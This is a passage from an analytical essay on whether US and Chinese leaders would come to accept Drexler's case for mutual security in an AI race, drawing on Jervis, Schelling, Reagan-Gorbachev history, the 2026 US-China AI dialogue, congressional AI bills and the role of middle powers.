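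## Which decision-makers would have to see the change, and do they?

Governments have ways to deal with developers who don't join a voluntary slowdown, but they will use them only if the people in charge think it worthwhile. Drexler's argument therefore depends on what particular people in Washington and Beijing come to believe, and when.

### Who would have to be convinced

A turn towards mutual security would need at least the consent of the following groups.

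| Who | What they would have to believe |
|---|---|
| Heads of government | A secure share of vast growth is worth more than a chance of dominance, and offering to share won't end their careers |
| Security advisers | A bid for dominance could fail disastrously, and the rival knows this too |
| Military planners | Defences can protect both sides at once, and inspections won't teach the enemy how to get past them |
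| Intelligence agencies | They could detect cheating early enough for their government to respond |
| Finance and trade officials | The growth is real and near, and a richer rival is not a loss |
| Legislators | An agreement would bind the other side as firmly as their own |
| Company leaders | Limits would apply to their competitors |
| Middle powers | The two leaders won't make a deal at their expense |

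These groups don't have equal influence. An American president can open talks alone, but a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate. President Carter signed a missile treaty in 1979, but the Senate never approved it. In China, Xi Jinping leads the party, the state and the armed forces, so fewer people need persuading, but he depends on what his subordinates dare to tell him. In January 2026, the defence ministry announced an investigation of his most senior general, Zhang Youxia. Officers who saw that may hesitate to bring Xi an unwelcome idea.

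Convincing one government would not be enough, and even convincing both might not be. In one version of Drexler's payoff table, a state should cooperate only if it is at least 77% sure that its rival will. Suppose the American president sees that mutual security is possible. He thinks there is an 80% chance that Xi sees it too, and a 90% chance that Xi would act on it if he did. That makes the chance that Xi cooperates 72%, which is below the threshold, so the president competes. If Xi makes the same estimate about the president, he competes as well, and they end up racing even though both wanted to cooperate. To avoid this, each leader has to know that the other has understood. Private intelligence can help, but a joint public statement does more, because each leader can see the other commit in front of his own officials.

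### Why they might miss it

Robert Jervis, who described the four worlds of attack and defence, also studied how leaders misread each other. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), he argued that leaders fit new evidence to what they already believe, and that they see a rival's behaviour as more planned and centrally directed than it is. Leaders who consider themselves peaceful also tend to assume that the rival knows this, so they see its arming as aggression when it may be arming only out of fear.

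The Chinese reaction in 2026 to an American offer of talks fits this pattern. Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had proposed a dialogue on AI because it feared China was gaining the upper hand (Asia Times, 2026). They expected further American controls, and thought these would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Someone who reads an offer of talks as a sign of weakness has little reason to concede anything in return.

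Institutions make such beliefs harder to change. Armed forces and intelligence agencies plan against a rival, and they promote the people who do it well. An officer knows which office to ask for money to counter a Chinese missile, but not which to ask for money to design defences that would also protect China. In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler tries to win these institutions over by pointing out that they would keep their work. Arms companies, spies and military laboratories would design, build and check defensive systems, using much of what they had developed during the race. This appeal to self-interest is shrewd, but if offensive technology can so easily become defensive, it can probably be turned back again, and the other side's planners would notice that.

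Some planners may understand the proposal and still think it wouldn't work. There are serious reasons for doubt, including the danger of partial shields and the difficulty of stopping every missile, and no one has yet demonstrated a defence that would make two great powers safe from each other. Drexler calls the neglect of mutual defence a failure of "knowledge and imagination", and expects AI to settle the question with open analysis deeper than any human could produce. However, that analysis might just repeat governments' own assumptions, as when AI models in simulated crises accepted the urgency in their briefings. A joint field trial of a modest defence, such as one against small drones, would probably persuade more officers than any report.

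### Changing course late

In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Drexler says it would be unrealistic to propose reversing current trends, and recommends preparing contingency plans instead. Engineers would study how quickly states could deploy defences and verification. Other analysts would work out how national interests might shift as the risks and opportunities changed. Specialists in rival countries would explain the possible gains to people who influence strategy on the other side.

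He also describes how a change might happen. Studies and unofficial talks between experts come first, while official policy stays the same. Growing uncertainty then discredits the old strategy, and officials turn to plans that already exist. AI works out the details, and inspections build enough confidence for both sides to change their forces quickly.

Some historical evidence supports this. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both superpowers, and within a year they agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. They could move fast partly because diplomats had been negotiating a test ban since 1958. The United States and China also have unofficial contacts. *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (Feng, 2026) describes a meeting in August 2026 of about 40 officials, scholars and business representatives. Its theme was "constructive strategic stability",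 which is far from a plan for joint defences.

But one side may see a chance to win before the change comes. The uncertainty Drexler relies on may fade late in the race, which is also when he expects governments to change course. A government that became confident of winning would have the least reason to share power just when its rival most needed it to. Drexler admits in a footnote that the rival might then see an existential threat and strike first. He advises looking for safer alternatives to any strategy that involves subjugating a nuclear superpower.

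The best argument for preparing early is that a faster change would reduce this danger. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that one side becomes confident of victory. The chance of this happening before the change is complete is 49% if the change takes three years, and 11% if it takes six months.

### Warnings and threats

One government may understand the opportunity before its rival does. Drexler suggests that it use "coercive cooperation", which means pressuring the rival to accept an arrangement that benefits both. The pressure is meant to overcome ignorance, inertia and distrust inside the rival government, where some officials may already agree, rather than to extract a concession as ordinary coercion does. The rival would be free to apply the same pressure in return.

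Drexler distinguishes between two kinds of pressure, threats and warnings, following Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A threat is a promise to punish, which the other side may doubt because punishing would also hurt the punisher. A warning describes what will follow from the situation anyway. "If you invade us, we will fight" is a warning, since any invaded country would fight. A promise to use nuclear weapons on behalf of an ally is a threat, because carrying it out might be suicidal. In an AI race, the warning would be that neither side can know who would win and that both could be destroyed. Drexler thinks this would be more believable and less provocative than a threat.

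Defense Secretary Robert McNamara tried something like this at a 1967 summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. He told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that if the Soviet Union defended its cities against missiles, the United States would have to build more missiles to get through. Kosygin rejected the argument because he saw nothing wrong with defending people. Five years later, the Soviet Union signed the treaty limiting missile defences. By then the United States had started building its own defences, so it is hard to say how much McNamara's warning would have achieved without that pressure.

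A warning about AI would also have to come from a government that seemed to believe it. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) notes that President Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. Chinese officials could reasonably wonder why they should slow down over a danger the American president doesn't take seriously.

Pressure can also look like ordinary hostility. Suppose Beijing thinks Washington is equally likely to want mutual security or domination. It expects a government that wants domination to apply pressure 95% of the time, and one that wants security to do so 40% of the time. Pressure from Washington would then raise Beijing's estimate that it wants domination from 50% to 70%. Now suppose Washington also offers to open its own drone factories to inspectors, which Beijing would expect from 60% of governments seeking security and 10% of those seeking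 domination. If Beijing treats the offer as separate evidence, its estimate falls to 28%. Coercive cooperation might therefore work if it includes an offer that a government seeking domination would be unlikely to make, while pressure alone would increase Beijing's suspicion.

Drexler adds that if a rival understands mutual security and still rejects it, the rival may be hostile, and further military preparations would be a natural response. But the government applying pressure can't easily tell whether its rival is hostile, unconvinced by the technology, or afraid of a trick. Jervis's work suggests that the government would assume hostility too often.

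### How Reagan and Gorbachev revised their views

In the early 1980s, President Reagan expanded the American armed forces, called the Soviet Union an evil empire and announced a missile defence programme. Soviet leaders saw this as possible preparation for war. From 1981, they ordered their intelligence officers abroad to look for signs of a surprise nuclear attack. Some officers didn't believe the signs they reported, but sent them because Moscow had asked for them. In November 1983, a NATO exercise called Able Archer rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, and some Soviet forces went on alert. Historians still disagree about how dangerous this was.

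Oleg Gordievsky, a Soviet intelligence officer secretly working for Britain, told his handlers about the fear in Moscow, and the British told Washington. Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he was surprised to learn that many Soviet leaders were genuinely afraid of the United States. In January 1984, he gave a much more conciliatory speech about the two countries' common interest in peace. Beth Fischer argues in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that Reagan's policy changed at about this time, more than a year before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power.

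Gorbachev then revised the Soviet view. At their first meeting, in Geneva in November 1985, he and Reagan jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The statement did not limit any weapons, but each leader now knew that the other had said it publicly. In 1986, Gorbachev told a party congress that security between the two countries could only be mutual.

At their next meeting, in Reykjavik in 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev came close to Drexler's proposal. They discussed abolishing nuclear weapons, and Reagan offered to share his missile defences so that neither side would need to fear them. Gorbachev replied that he couldn't take this seriously when the United States wouldn't even share oil-well equipment or milking machines. The talks broke down over whether the Americans could test the defences outside laboratories. An American president who offered to share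 AI-designed defences with China while restricting its access to chips could expect a similar answer.

The timing of Soviet concessions only partly supports the view that Reagan's military build-up forced the Soviet Union to negotiate. The Soviet government walked out of arms talks when new American missiles began to arrive in Europe in November 1983, and it made its large concessions only under Gorbachev. American pressure may have strengthened his case for making them, but it had not persuaded his predecessors.

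Four years passed between Able Archer and the treaty that abolished a class of missiles. Reagan and Gorbachev had time to meet repeatedly, fail to agree at Reykjavik and try again. If AI shifted power within a year or two, leaders might have time for only one attempt at an agreement.

### What the two governments plan for

American policy documents still describe AI mainly as a race. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" and for countering Chinese influence in international bodies. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the armed forces to become "AI-first" and to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment. Drexler would want planners to conclude almost the opposite. The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to combine its drone work. DefenseScoop reported in December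 2026 that an internal memo of November 30 sets a target for the command to begin operating by October 1, 2027.

Three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that China had ordered few of the chips it was still allowed to buy because it was building its own. He thought China was probably many years behind. If he is right, the controls protect a long American lead. They also give China a reason to stop relying on the suppliers whose records could help inspectors count its chips.

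China's plans are competitive too. Its 2017 AI strategy aims to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and its military writers expect AI to transform warfare. In diplomacy, however, China presents itself as the advocate of common rules. It published a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023 and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in 2025. At a meeting with American visitors in October 2026, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the two countries should discuss globally applicable standards, so that AI would serve "common prosperity" and "common security", according to Xinhua's report *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts* (2026). Those phrases are closer to Drexler's language than anything in the American plan. But they impose no limit on China, and its AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South, would give it more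 influence over any rules that followed.

### Did the November talks happen?

The American and Chinese leaders agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* After the summit, the Heritage Foundation judged in *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) that strategic competition was unchanged and that further contact would do no more than limit the risks. In Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026), however, former American officials describe the talks as a source of insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That benefit may help win support for the talks in Washington, but it also gives Beijing a good reason to say little in them.

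Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) cites China's commerce ministry as saying that the first session took place in New York in September, as part of trade negotiations. Bessent led the American side. Finance and trade officials may be well placed to see the value of shared growth, but they don't decide what weapons to build. The armed forces hold their own talks, and in September they agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

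Both governments published the result of Xi's visit to Washington later that month. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), has the same two commitments but calls the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI of every kind. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed on this term, but the Chinese text doesn't use it. The disagreement is trivial, but it shows how easily two governments can give different accounts of the same meeting.

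On November 10, Bessent said that the leaders' next meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). According to the same report, Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The plan included no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

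After Trump and Xi met on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to stay under human control, but it includes no pledge about military use. Neither account mentions an exchange of testing methods, a working incident channel or a separate session of the dialogue, so it remains unconfirmed whether the dialogue itself met.

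Even the American version of the military pledge is vague. Bessent referred to both "any military decisions" and "major" ones, and some defences may have to act too fast for human approval. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the pledge will work. In 2024, President Biden and Xi made a narrower statement that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

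The incident channel could be more useful, because an AI that attacks foreign computers by accident may look like a deliberate weapon. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would follow an alert. The channel would also be useless if the other side didn't answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, argue for regular contact before an emergency.

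Both governments have publicly recognised that AI could cause accidents neither wants. In these statements, neither leader suggested that AI could make both countries secure, or so rich that dominance would hardly matter. The leaders may believe this privately, but planners on the other side have to work from what they can see.

### Congress and the middle powers

Congress could give an American promise more weight by putting it into law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three major proposals, none of which has passed. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican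 backer, would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

That last power matters most for relations with China, because a president can't offer to slow American companies without a legal means of doing it. But most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start, which is long enough for three of the 145-day training runs described earlier. Legislators will also ask why they should restrain only their own companies. To address this, they could write a limit that takes effect only once China adopts a matching one that inspectors can check.

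Middle powers can make cooperation between the United States and China easier or harder, but they can't force it. The Netherlands and Japan supply machines that chipmakers need, so they could help trace where advanced chips go. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests leading American models, and similar institutes could give both rivals evidence from a third party. Countries with less technology can offer sites for neutral inspectors or monitoring equipment. They can also join one side's bloc in return for protection and access to AI. That may be the safest choice for a small country, but if most small countries do it, few will be left that both rivals trust.

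Outsiders also tried to help in the 1980s. In 1986 six countries, including India, Mexico and Sweden, offered to monitor a halt to American and Soviet nuclear tests. Their plan never took effect. But that same summer, scientists working with an American environmental group set up earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site, with Soviet permission and without a treaty.
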